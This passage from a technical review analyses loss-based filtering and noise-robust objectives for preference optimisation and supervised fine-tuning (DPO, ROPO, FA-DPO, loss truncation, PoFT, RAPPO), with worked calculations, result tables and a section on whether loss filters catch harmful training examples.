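Their argument concerns labels that are flipped at random. If a share P of annotators would prefer the better response and labels are flipped at a rate η, the best DPO model for these labels gives the better response a probability of P − (2P − 1)η. When η is 30 percent, this probability is 66 percent if P is 90 percent and 54 percent if P is 60 percent.

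Now take two pairs with P = 60 percent, one labelled correctly and the other reversed. The best model gives the recorded label a probability of 54 percent in the first case and 46 percent in the second, so the losses are 0.62 and 0.78. The reversed pair does have the higher loss. But a model still in training can miss each probability by some amount δ, and if δ reaches 4 percentage points, the two pairs can change places. In general, the order is certain only if

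δ < (1 − 2η)/2 × (P₁ + P₂ − 1)

where P₁ and P₂ belong to the two pairs. For equally clear pairs the limits are as follows.

| Labels flipped | Annotators split 60 to 40 | Annotators split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 32 points |
| 30% | 4 points | 16 points |
| 40% | 2 points | 8 points |

The mathematics is correct, but it does not show that the DPO loss fails. Keeping errors within the limit guarantees the right order even in the worst case, but a model with larger errors may still rank most pairs correctly. Suppose that in the 60-to-40 case with 30 percent flips, the model's errors on the two probabilities are independent and uniformly distributed up to 10 points in either direction. The largest errors are then two and a half times the limit, yet the reversed pair still has the higher loss 82 percent of the time.

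Liang and colleagues contrast the 4-point limit with a limit of 50 points for the term that they add to the loss. This comparison is misleading because the limits measure distances from different targets. Under their term, the best model gives the better response a probability of 100 percent, whereas DPO's target is 54 percent. An untrained model gives 50 percent for every pair, so it starts 50 points from the first target and 4 points from the second. For equally clear pairs, each limit equals this starting distance, so both conditions require the model to have moved closer to its target on both pairs.

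For any one model, the new loss and DPO's loss rank the pairs in exactly the same order, because both fall as the margin rises. Any advantage in detection must therefore come from training the model with the new loss. Only part of the objection still holds. Noise pulls DPO's target probabilities towards 50 percent, so an error of a given size in the model's estimates puts more pairs in the wrong order than it would if the targets were further apart.

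### How ROPO trains, filters and refills

ROPO's added term is σ(−s), the probability that the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded label. The whole loss on a pair is

4α/(1 + α)² × ( −log σ(s) + α × σ(−s) )

with α = 14 in the main experiments. The added term always lies between 0 and 1. The DPO term remains, at about a quarter of its usual size, so the loss as a whole has no upper bound, but it grows more slowly than DPO's when the model strongly contradicts a label.

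Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels does not change which model minimises the expected value of the term ROPO adds to the DPO loss. The term's values for a label and for the reversed label always sum to 1, so flipping labels at rate η turns an expected loss of L into (1 − 2η)L + η, which is lowest where L is lowest if η is below one half. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) classes ROPO's whole loss as symmetric, the class of losses with this property, but only the added term is. The drawback is that the term pushes a 60-to-40 preference towards 100 to 0. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly because its softer probabilities may protect minority views.

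The effect on training is easiest to see in the gradient weights.

| Margin s | DPO weight | ROPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.396 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.996 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.585 |
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.306 |

Unlike DPO, ROPO gives the most gradient weight to pairs with a reward margin near zero. The weight levels off at about 0.25 for pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model's preference, so ROPO reduces the influence of suspicious pairs before it removes any.

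Liang and colleagues remove pairs by iterative trimming, dropping 20 percent of the pairs in each round. They show that allowing fractional weights with a fixed sum would not change the rule, because the best weights are still 0 or 1. They also tried dropping 10 and 30 percent and found that 20 or 30 percent worked better than 10.

Dropping a pair also loses its prompt. A prompt about discrimination at work may be valuable even if an annotator mislabeled the pair. ROPO therefore samples three new responses from the model for each discarded prompt and pairs each with both original responses, which gives six candidate pairs. In every pair, the original response is labeled as chosen and the new one as rejected. ROPO then adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This labeling assumes that the original responses are better than anything the model generates, which becomes less plausible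 as the model improves. Taking the lowest loss also selects a pair that the model already ranks as labeled.

Liang and colleagues tested ROPO on TL;DR and two dialogue datasets, flipping 0, 20 or 40 percent of the labels at random. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of an older OpenAI model, or against the chosen summaries for TL;DR. The win rates in percent, at the three flip rates in order, were:

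| Model and dataset | DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 86.2 / 82.7 | 91.1 / 88.6 / 87.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 69.8 / 68.3 / 65.8 | 75.4 / 76.3 / 74.0 |
| Mistral-7B, TL;DR | 63.0 / 56.8 / 49.6 | 79.0 / 77.8 / 75.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 68.9 / 69.4 / 66.7 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca Comparison | 51.1 / 46.1 / 44.7 | 55.9 / 54.4 / 54.5 |
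| Llama-2-7B, TL;DR | 56.8 / 42.4 / 35.2 | 78.8 / 78.0 / 79.2 |

Raising the share of deliberately flipped labels from zero to 40 percent lowered ROPO's score by at most 3.4 points and DPO's by between 4 and 22. ROPO also led by a wide margin on TL;DR with no added flips. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to errors already in the dataset, but ROPO also trained on new pairs that DPO never saw, which may explain part of it.

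In tests of Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the new loss contributed about twice as much to the gain as filtering did, with either 20 or 40 percent of the labels flipped. Liang and colleagues nevertheless call filtering the most effective part of the method. With 40 percent flipped, DPO had a win rate of 82.7 percent. Changing the loss alone raised this to 86.3, adding filtering raised it to 88.1, and refilling the discarded prompts lowered it slightly to 87.7. Each win rate has a standard error of about one point on the 805 test prompts, so the contribution of filtering is uncertain.

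One direct test of detection used Llama-2-7B on TL;DR. Among the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss, 60 percent had flipped labels when the model had trained with ROPO, and about 34 percent when it had trained with DPO. These figures are the filter's precision, the share of removed pairs whose labels were flipped. Its recall is the share of all flipped pairs that it removes. If 20 percent of all labels were flipped, recall would equal precision, and removing these pairs would cut the noise rate among the rest to 10 percent with ROPO and 16.5 percent with DPO. If 40 percent were flipped, recall would be only 30 percent with ROPO and 17 percent with DPO, and the DPO filter would catch fewer flipped pairs than removing the same number at random.

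The gain in final performance also appears in one-epoch training, at least for some models. *PLC-DPO* compares ROPO with DPO on UltraFeedback, with no added flips and one epoch of training each. On UltraFeedback's test prompts, ROPO won 58.6 percent of comparisons when the trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, 56.0 percent when it was the 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2, and 49.5 percent when it was Qwen2.5-1.5B. These results do not separate the effect of the filter from that of the loss.

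### Errors that depend on the pair

Random flips are a favourable test for a detector because many of them fall on clear pairs, where they stand out. Tired or hurried annotators probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs. Luo and colleagues work out how well anyone could detect such mistakes from a single label. Suppose that the detector knows the true margin d between the two responses and that a flip is as likely as not. Its lowest possible error rate is then

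1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

which is simply the share of annotators who would honestly choose the less popular response. It is 10 percent when annotators split 90 to 10, and 40 percent when they split 60 to 40. Changing the loss cannot improve on this, because the calculation already assumes perfect knowledge of the preferences. To recover every flip in a dataset of n pairs, the detector needs true margins somewhat above log n. For 60,000 pairs that is about 11, a margin at which only one annotator in 60,000 would honestly disagree.

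Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, half of them clear (90 to 10) and half close (60 to 40), and 200 of the labels are wrong. If the flips are random, the best DPO model has a loss of 1.35 on an unpopular label in the clear half and 0.30 on a popular one. If all 200 flips fall in the close half, the losses there are 0.73 on an unpopular label and 0.65 on a popular one, which are hard to tell apart. The highest losses, at 2.30, are then on about 50 pairs in the clear half where an annotator honestly took the minority view. Trimming would remove all of these before it removed any flipped label. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) finds that the DPO loss on held-out pairs correlates with the gap between the responses' ratings, so ranking by loss partly sorts pairs by how close they are.

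Another difficulty arises when errors follow a pattern that the model can learn. Xu and colleagues created such errors with a formula that scored each pair on features such as response length, the responses' probability under the language model and the size of the margin. They flipped the label of every pair whose score passed a threshold, adjusting the formula to flip 10 to 40 percent of the data. Pairs with similar features therefore tend to be flipped together, and the wrong label becomes the usual one among them. Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, they removed pairs whose two responses had nearly equal ratings, so this experiment tests predictable errors, not swaps between close responses.

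With Pythia-1B, a small language model, the accuracy on clean test pairs was as follows, in percent.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO | HH Golden: DPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2 | 70.8 | 73.1 | 98.9 | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| 10% | 61.8 | 64.9 | 67.2 | 93.5 | 93.3 | 99.2 |
| 20% | 58.6 | 58.9 | 69.8 | 83.5 | 82.9 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 55.4 | 55.2 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 99.0 |
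| 40% | 51.9 | 54.1 | 70.8 | 58.6 | 62.0 | 98.8 |

On HH Golden, the accuracy of both DPO and ROPO stays close to the share of labels that were not flipped. This would be expected if the models had learned which kinds of pair Xu and colleagues reversed and had reversed their own preferences to match. The flipped pairs would then have low losses, so a loss filter would keep them. ROPO protected the quality of the model's answers better than it protected accuracy. With 20 percent flips on HH Golden, the model trained with ROPO beat the starting model on 54 percent of prompts, compared with 30 percent for DPO. In the ICML version of *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that the method outperforms all baselines under four practical kinds of noise as well as random flips. The accuracies above show that this advantage does not extend to every kind of pair-dependent error.

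FA-DPO deals with predictable errors by modelling the pattern. Besides the probability p that the language model gives to the recorded label, it estimates the chance ε that an error reversed the label, using a logistic regression on the features of the pair. The loss is

−log( (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) )

With ε = 0 this is the DPO loss. With ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 it pulls the model towards the opposite label. For example, DPO gives a pair at a margin of −2 a weight of 0.88. FA-DPO reduces the weight to 0.23 if ε is 0.2, and to about −0.10 if ε is 0.9. Unlike a ranking by loss alone, FA-DPO can therefore treat two pairs with the same loss differently when their features differ.

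The advantage held for larger models. With 40 percent of UltraFeedback labels flipped, FA-DPO was 78.9 percent accurate with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 66.6 for ROPO and 65.0 for DPO. With Mistral-7B the figures were 78.5, 64.4 and 62.1. Xu and colleagues report that estimated and actual flip probabilities correlated at 0.935, and that the estimates for flipped and unflipped pairs were clearly separated. They do not give precision or recall for detecting flips.

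However, the experiment suits FA-DPO unusually well, because Xu and colleagues used logistic formulas both to generate the errors and to estimate them. They made the task harder by giving the estimator only the length features, but length accounted for most of the pattern, since the estimated flip probability had a 0.95 correlation with average response length. Real annotators' mistakes may depend on things such features don't capture, such as whether the annotators noticed a factual error. The theory has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues prove that the language model learns the right preferences if the flip estimates are accurate, and that the flip estimates converge quickly if the language model's preferences are accurate, but neither is accurate at the start of training.

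## Trimming when training on written demonstrations

Before preference training, developers usually put a model through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example is a prompt with one written response for the model to imitate, so there is no rejected response and no margin. The loss comes from the text itself. The model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) of the response in turn, and the loss of the whole response is

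loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2) − … − log p(token N)

where each probability takes the prompt and the earlier tokens into account. The unit is the nat. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.61.

Losses on written demonstrations, unlike DPO losses, vary between examples from the first step, because a pretrained model already assigns higher probability to some texts than to others. A trainer can therefore rank the examples by loss before any fine-tuning. But this ranking initially measures how unusual each text is, which may have little to do with how good it is.

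### Loss truncation

Kang and Hashimoto (2020) argued in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation* that models reproduce the errors in their training texts because log loss has no upper limit. If ten of 100 similar news articles have a headline with a weekday that the article never mentions, log loss is lowest when the model adds such a weekday 10 percent of the time. Its average loss for this choice is then 0.33 nats. A model that did so only 0.1 percent of the time would write better headlines, but its average loss would be 0.69 nats, because each of the ten bad headlines would have a loss of 6.91 nats instead of 2.30. If the probability fell to zero, the loss would be infinite.

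Loss truncation removes whole examples during training:

1. Warm up by training on all the data with the ordinary loss. Even a headline with an invented fact can teach grammar.
2. Keep a histogram of the last 10,000 losses and read off the threshold that the highest share c of them exceed. Update it every 10,000 examples.
3. From then on, update the model only on examples below the threshold.

The threshold comes from many batches, so the number of examples removed can vary from batch to batch. This avoids the main drawback of trimming a fixed share of each batch.

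Kang and Hashimoto also proved an upper bound on the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well an ideal judge could tell the model's texts from the human ones. The square of this distance is at most half the model's excess log loss on the kept data, plus 2c + c². If the model fits the kept data perfectly and c = 0.1, the distance is at most 0.46. The bound exceeds 1 when c is above about 0.41, so it guarantees nothing for their main experiment, which used c = 0.6.

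That experiment trained a model to write headlines for articles in Gigaword, a news dataset. Kang and Hashimoto classified 300 of the headlines by hand and found that 35 percent contained facts missing from the article. These had an average loss of 34.3, versus 20.5 for the faithful ones, and made up over 80 percent of the headlines with a loss above 40. Loss was clearly related to faithfulness, but if the 300 are typical and c = 0.6 means that training dropped 60 percent of the headlines, as their definition implies, then at least 25 of every 60 dropped headlines were faithful.

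Trimming raised human-judged quality from 0.58 to 0.70 and lowered diversity from 0.98 to 0.88. Crowd workers rated the factual accuracy of headlines from the model trained with trimming at 3.79, above the 3.63 they gave to human-written ones. For this test, however, Kang and Hashimoto also generated many headlines and chose at random among the tenth with the lowest loss. They did not apply this second filter to the ordinarily trained model, whose best score was 3.51, so it is unclear how much trimming alone contributed. With the second filter, diversity fell to 0.12. In a smaller test on restaurant descriptions, trimming alone raised the overlap with reference texts (the BLEU score) from 0.64 to 0.72.

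Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, checked whether bad references have higher losses. They fine-tuned a summarization model on five datasets and counted a reference as non-factual if it contained a name, number or similar detail missing from the source. Before fine-tuning, factual and non-factual references had almost the same loss. After one epoch, non-factual references had a higher average loss on all five datasets, but the two distributions overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them cleanly.

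One cause is that most tokens in a bad reference are ordinary. In Cochrane, a set of medical reviews, some reference summaries state that the evidence is current to a particular date, although the source gives no date. The wording is standard, so only the date is hard to predict. Flores and Cohan therefore tried basing the threshold only on the loss for names, numbers and similar details. The table gives the percentage of generated texts that contained an unsupported detail.

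| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Loss truncation | Threshold on details only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 |
| MedEasi | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| ASSET | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 |
| XSum | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 |

Loss truncation helped on every dataset despite the overlap, though by less than ten points on three of them. The narrower threshold did better only on Cochrane and ASSET. On Cochrane it improved accuracy but lowered ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the expert-written summaries, from 37.6 to 21.8. On XSum, a set of one-line news summaries, the unsupported details had a lower average loss than the supported ones after one epoch (0.95 against 1.35), so a high loss no longer indicated an error.

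### Summed and per-token loss

A response of 20 tokens at 2.0 nats each has a total loss of 40 nats, while one of 200 tokens at 1.0 nat each has a total of 200. Trimming by total loss removes the long response first, although the model predicts its tokens better, while trimming by average loss per token removes the short one first. Both definitions are in use, so "the highest-loss examples" can mean two different sets of texts.

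Trimming by summed loss penalizes examples for being long. On a dataset of worked solutions, it would remove the longest ones first, even if they were all correct. Kang and Hashimoto's losses of 20 to 34 nats for a headline must be sums, so part of the gap they found may exist because headlines with extra facts are longer.

Averaging has two problems. First, it dilutes local errors. If a false date adds 8 nats and every other token adds 0.5, the average is 1.25 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.54 in a text of 200. Second, averages vary more for short texts. If token losses were independent and equally spread, the average over 20 tokens would vary about three times as much as the average over 200, so short responses would be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. A trainer could avoid this by ranking each response only against others of similar length, but averaging would still dilute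 local errors.

### Error norm truncation

A token can have a low probability because it is wrong, because many other words would have done as well, or because the model has not yet learned enough to predict anything. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, separate these cases by looking at the probabilities of all the other tokens. Their score, the error norm, is the distance between the model's predicted distribution and one that puts all the probability on the recorded token:

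error norm = √( (1 − p)² + the sum of the squared probabilities of all other tokens )

where p is the probability of the recorded token. The method trims tokens with a high error norm. If p is 0.01, the norm depends on where the other 99 percent goes.

| Remaining probability | Loss | Error norm |
|---|---|---|
| Spread thinly over the whole vocabulary | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| Shared equally by nine alternatives | 4.61 | 1.04 |
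| All on one alternative | 4.61 | 1.40 |

Only the last case suggests an error, since the model confidently expected something else. A correct but surprising fact can look the same, however.

To test error norm truncation on English-to-French translation, Li, Xu and colleagues added faulty training pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the source. With half as many faulty pairs as clean ones, ordinary training reached a BLEU score of 28.6, loss truncation 29.4 and error norm truncation 32.4, compared with 36.5 for ordinary training on clean data. With a tenth as many, ordinary training did best, scoring 34.9, while the two trimming methods scored 33.2 and 33.3.

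This comparison changes both the score and the unit removed, because loss truncation removes whole sentences and error norm truncation removes tokens. A separate test used each score to remove whole sentences. With 60 percent of the sentences removed, ranking by error norm scored 0.88 BLEU higher than ranking by loss and 2.43 higher than random removal, so ranking by loss gave most of the improvement over random removal.

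Ranking preference pairs by the error norm on their labels gives the same order as ranking them by loss. A label has only two possible values, so if the model gives the recorded label probability p, the other value gets 1 − p. The error norm is then √2 × (1 − p), which, like the loss, rises as p falls.

### Trimming tokens in current models

Recent work on instruction tuning mostly trims tokens too. The usual reason, given in *Forgetting* (2025), is that discarding a whole noisy example also discards its useful tokens. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report the strongest results in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They fine-tuned four models on mathematical solutions and ignored every token to which the model gave a probability below 0.2 (a loss above 1.61 nats). They also tried replacing −log p with −p, which keeps every token but gives the unlikely ones little influence. The scores are averages over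 five mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Tokens below 0.2 removed | −p loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 6.49 | 10.33 | 10.56 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.49 | 11.10 | 18.65 | 19.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 14.97 | 17.00 | 32.04 | 32.75 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 38.16 | 36.51 |

These large gains don't show that the removed tokens were wrong. Li, Qiu and colleagues describe the tokens as acting like noise for a strong model, but did not check them for errors. A correct step in an unfamiliar style would also have a low probability. In a further test on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training on only the most probable 10 percent of tokens beat ordinary training on all of them. It seems unlikely that the other 90 percent were mostly mistakes. A better explanation is that these models could already do much of the mathematics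 and lost some of that ability when trained to copy unfamiliar wording.

The advantage disappears when the model knows little about the task. On medical questions, the −p loss and ordinary SFT did about equally well. On puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent after ordinary SFT and none after training with −p. Li, Qiu and colleagues did not test the 0.2 cutoff on these puzzles, but the average token probability was about 0.01 before training. At most about 5 percent of the tokens could therefore have reached 0.2, so the cutoff would have removed almost everything the model needed to learn.

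Other recent methods trim different parts of the ranking. *Which Tokens Should SFT Actually Learn?* (2026) removes both the tokens that the model already predicts confidently and those it assigns very low probability, and reports gains over ordinary SFT for six models, again mainly in mathematics. *TailSFT* (2026) drops whole examples whose loss has fallen furthest since the start of training, so it keeps the hard ones.

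*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, drops whole high-loss examples. About 5 to 10 percent of its samples formed a high-loss tail. The filter removes a sample only if its loss exceeds both a quantile of the batch and a fixed minimum, so it removes nothing from a batch whose losses are all low. According to the paper, a large loss alone does not prove that the human's action was incorrect.

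### Fluent answers that are false or harmful

The errors that are worrying for alignment are often fluent and easy to predict. For example, a user might ask whether mixing bleach with vinegar makes a stronger cleaner. One response is "Yes, the two work very well together and will leave your kitchen sparkling." Another is "No: acid + hypochlorite gives off Cl₂, toxic." The first response is dangerous, but its stock phrases might give it an average loss of only 1 nat per token, compared with 3 for the correct but oddly written warning. Trimming would then remove the warning and keep the dangerous advice.

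A starting model that already refuses harmful requests should assign a lower probability to a compliant response. But the high loss may be limited to the opening. If the word "Sure" has a loss of 8 nats and the next 199 tokens average 0.7, the whole response averages 0.74 and would probably pass the filter.

We found no published experiment that reports the loss separately for safe and unsafe responses in a mixed fine-tuning set, or that tests a loss filter on such a set, so we don't know how often harmful responses would pass the filter.

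Choi, Du and Li (2024) ran the closest experiment, in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They built training sets of 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, 10 to 30 percent of them harmful, and filtered them using the model's internal representations. Their method finds the directions along which these representations vary most and removes the examples that lie far out along them, so it targets outliers in content, regardless of their loss. With 30 percent harmful data, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful responses to 40.9 percent of test questions after ordinary fine-tuning, 29.6 percent after filtering, 37.5 percent after removing the same number of examples at random, and 32.0 percent after removing exactly the examples labelled harmful. The harmful data hardly changed how closely the model's answers to benign questions matched the reference answers, so a developer who checked only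 those answers would have missed the problem.

A useful filter would have to catch nearly all the harmful examples. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) mixed harmful examples into Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, and found that standard SFT compromised safety at every share tested, from 1 to 9 percent. If a filter removed 100 examples from a set of 1,000, including 72 of its 90 harmful ones, the remaining data would still be 2 percent harmful, which is within the range that compromised safety.

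Filters based on content also miss some harmful samples. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), the best moderation method tried, GPT-4o, caught 1,108 of 1,500 harmful questions, or 74 percent. Text that isn't openly harmful can make a model less safe too. *DataShield* (2026) removed the 20 percent of samples judged riskiest for safety from two ordinary instruction datasets. This made the fine-tuned models safer, but some were still much less safe than before fine-tuning.

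### PoFT's comparison with aligned models

A second model can help distinguish a bad text from one that the trained model merely finds difficult. Fan, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use three existing chat models for this in their method, PoFT. Let r be the trained model's average log-probability per token for a response, and a the same quantity averaged over the three chat models. The loss is −log σ(r − a), and its gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient (with the loss averaged per token) multiplied by

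weight = A / (A + P)

where A = exp(a) and P = exp(r) are the typical probabilities per token under the chat models and the trained model. Four hypothetical responses show how this differs from trimming.

| Chat models (A) | Trained model (P) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Trimming by the trained model's own per-token loss would remove the second and third responses first. PoFT gives the second the most weight because the chat models give it a high probability. The third, which might be correct but unusual, keeps half its weight. The fourth gets little weight despite its low loss. A fluent harmful answer could be treated the same way if the chat models give it a low probability, but the probability would have to be low throughout the text, because averaging dilutes the effect of a few unlikely tokens here too.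 Fan and colleagues did not test this. Their artificial noise was responses paired with the wrong prompts and corrupted by inserting, deleting and changing characters.

Mistral-7B trained on OpenHermes, a large instruction dataset, averaged 61.94 on six benchmarks with ordinary SFT and 63.52 with PoFT. The gain was less than half a point on two other datasets. PoFT's advantage grew when Fan and colleagues added 50,000 noisy examples to OpenHermes.

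They also used the chat models' average log-probability to remove examples outright, which amounts to trimming by the per-token loss of fixed outside models. Ordinary SFT worked best when they kept the top 40 percent of the data. But in their comparison of filters, this score raised the average only from 61.94 to 62.14. Three existing filters based on other measures of quality or complexity, each removing 20 percent of the data, raised it to between 64.04 and 64.71, more than PoFT achieved on the full dataset. Training with PoFT on the data kept by these three filters added about another 0.2 points.

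## Trimming only the pairs on which the reference model disagrees with the label

PoFT needs three outside chat models to distinguish bad text from unfamiliar text. DPO training already uses a second model, the reference model, whose probabilities for both responses are part of the margin. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses those probabilities to limit which pairs a loss filter can remove. Its method, RAPPO (Reliable Alignment for Preference Policy Optimization), drops high-loss pairs only from the unaligned subset, where the reference model does not favour the chosen response by more than a set ratio. It keeps all other pairs, however high their loss.

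Zhu and colleagues argue that when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences, ambiguous pairs can dominate the gradient, which makes the trained model generalize worse. How much this matters depends on how often reference models contradict the labels.

### How often reference models contradict the labels

A model that writes well can still be bad at identifying the better of two responses. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. They tested ten models of the kind used as reference models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B, on 1,000 examples from each of several preference datasets. Accuracy was rarely high except on Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise. Fine-tuning on the chosen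 responses did not raise it much, which is unsurprising because such training does not compare them with the rejected ones.

Preference training doesn't fix the problem. On AlpacaFarm's validation set, four models already trained with DPO or RLHF gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 40 to 42 percent of pairs, which is below chance. Length probably explains part of this, since chosen responses are usually longer and every extra token lowers a response's total probability. When Chen and colleagues compared average log-probabilities per token instead, the same models favored the chosen response in 53 or 54 percent of pairs.

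They also worked out what perfect DPO training would achieve. Call the logarithm of p(chosen)/p(rejected) a model's log-ratio for the pair, so that a negative log-ratio means the model ranks the pair against its label. If a share P of annotators prefers the chosen response, the ideal model has

log-ratio = reference log-ratio + (1/β) × log( P / (1 − P) )

With β = 0.1 and P = 80 percent, the added term is 13.9. A pair that starts at −30 under the reference model ends at −16.1, so the ideal model still ranks it against a label that four in five annotators support. But the formula allows high accuracy for most datasets and settings of β. For three of the four AlpacaFarm models, the median ideal accuracy was 97 to 99 percent under either scoring method, far above the accuracy they reached.

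The DPO loss helps to explain the shortfall. To rank the pair at −30 correctly, a model must raise its log-ratio to 0, which takes a margin of 3. By then the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049 and the gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.047, so the pair has little effect on training just before its ranking would change. Chen and colleagues proved that DPO can be practically unable to reverse a wrong ranking even when the reference model is only slightly mistaken, and in their experiments it rarely reversed one.

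A newer paper, *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), computed log-ratios on the UltraFeedback training set with stronger models. It used three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, a fine-tuned one, and one already trained with SimPO. The stronger versions disagreed with the labels less often, but even the SimPO version disagreed on about 45 percent of pairs. This figure isn't comparable to the UltraFeedback result of Chen and colleagues, who counted a model as right only if it ranked all four responses to a prompt correctly, which happens by chance one time in 24.

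The choice of checkpoint also matters. Developers usually take the fine-tuned checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations and use it both as the reference model and as the starting point for preference training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, report that this choice often fails because learning to imitate responses conflicts with learning to tell good ones from bad. They instead picked the checkpoint by how well it already fit the preference data, which raised the length-controlled win rate on one standard recipe by up to 67.6 percent in relative terms. A different checkpoint would also give RAPPO a different unaligned subset, even with the same data and threshold.

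Disagreement with the labels is a narrow measure. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) defines it as a probability over a stated distribution of pairs, not as a complete measure of human preference, capability or alignment. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the trained model is close to the reference model, but move in opposite directions once the trained model moves too far away. "Unaligned" in RAPPO therefore means only that one model and one label disagree, or nearly do.

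### How RAPPO chooses the pairs to drop

The conference poster by Zhu and colleagues gives the procedure, in which q is the number of pairs to remove:

1. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
2. For each pair, divide the reference model's probability for the chosen response by its probability for the rejected one. If the result is at most a threshold τ, the pair is unaligned.
3. Rank the unaligned pairs by their current loss.
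4. Drop the q unaligned pairs with the highest loss and update the model on the rest of the batch, aligned and unaligned.

In an example batch of four pairs with β = 0.1, τ = 1 and q = 1, a pair is unaligned if its reference log-ratio is zero or negative, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

| Pair | Reference log-ratio | Current log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
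| A | 30 | 10 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| B | −20 | −30 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| C | −5 | 5 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| D | 4 | 24 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |

Plain trimming drops A, which has the highest loss. RAPPO can drop only B or C, and it drops B.

The two rules differ here because the DPO loss measures movement since the start of training. The current model still ranks A as labelled, but less firmly than the reference model did, perhaps because updates on other pairs have weakened the preference. If the label on A is correct, further training on A can restore the preference, but plain trimming would prevent this. The label on B is more suspect, because the reference model disagreed with it and training on the rest of the data has moved the model further from it. The reference model also disagreed with the label on C, but the trained model now agrees with it, so C stays.

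However, RAPPO doesn't stop one pair from dominating a batch. After it drops B, pair A supplies 69 percent of the remaining gradient weight. It also doesn't necessarily drop the pair that the model ranks most wrongly. Suppose one unaligned pair has moved from −40 to −45 and another from −2 to −9. Their losses are 0.97 and 1.10, so RAPPO keeps the first and drops the second, on which the reference model was nearly neutral.

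Zhu and colleagues describe the pairs they remove as the "hardest, most ambiguous samples", but difficulty and ambiguity are different properties. If ambiguous means that the two responses are about equally good, a model that has learned this gives the pair a loss of about 0.69 whichever response is labeled as preferred. The pairs with the highest loss are those on which the model has moved firmly against the label. Some of these will have swapped labels and others will be hard examples, but neither kind is ambiguous in this sense.

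Like other trimming within a batch, this selection adds little computation. Zhu and colleagues say adding RAPPO to any DPO-type algorithm takes only a few lines of code. Large training runs may need slightly more, because they split a batch across several processors. If eight processors handle four pairs each, dropping the worst pair on each processor can remove different pairs than dropping the worst eight of all 32. The second rule requires the processors to share their losses before the update.

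### The tie at the first step

At the first step, every pair in any batch has the same DPO loss, 0.693, so the loss cannot rank the unaligned pairs. The split into aligned and unaligned pairs already works because it depends only on the reference model. The program therefore drops whichever q unaligned pairs its sorting routine puts first. Zhu and colleagues do not give a rule for ties on their poster.

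With 60,000 pairs and batches of 32, an epoch has 1,875 steps, so a tie at one step affects whether at most a few pairs are dropped. The steps that follow are more of a concern. Once the margins have spread to between −0.01 and 0.01, the losses run from 0.688 to 0.698, and RAPPO still drops the top q, although no pair has an unusually high loss. While the differences stay this small, the method removes something close to a random sample of the unaligned pairs. *PLC-DPO* avoids acting on such small differences by starting with ordinary DPO, but RAPPO's published steps include no such warm-up.

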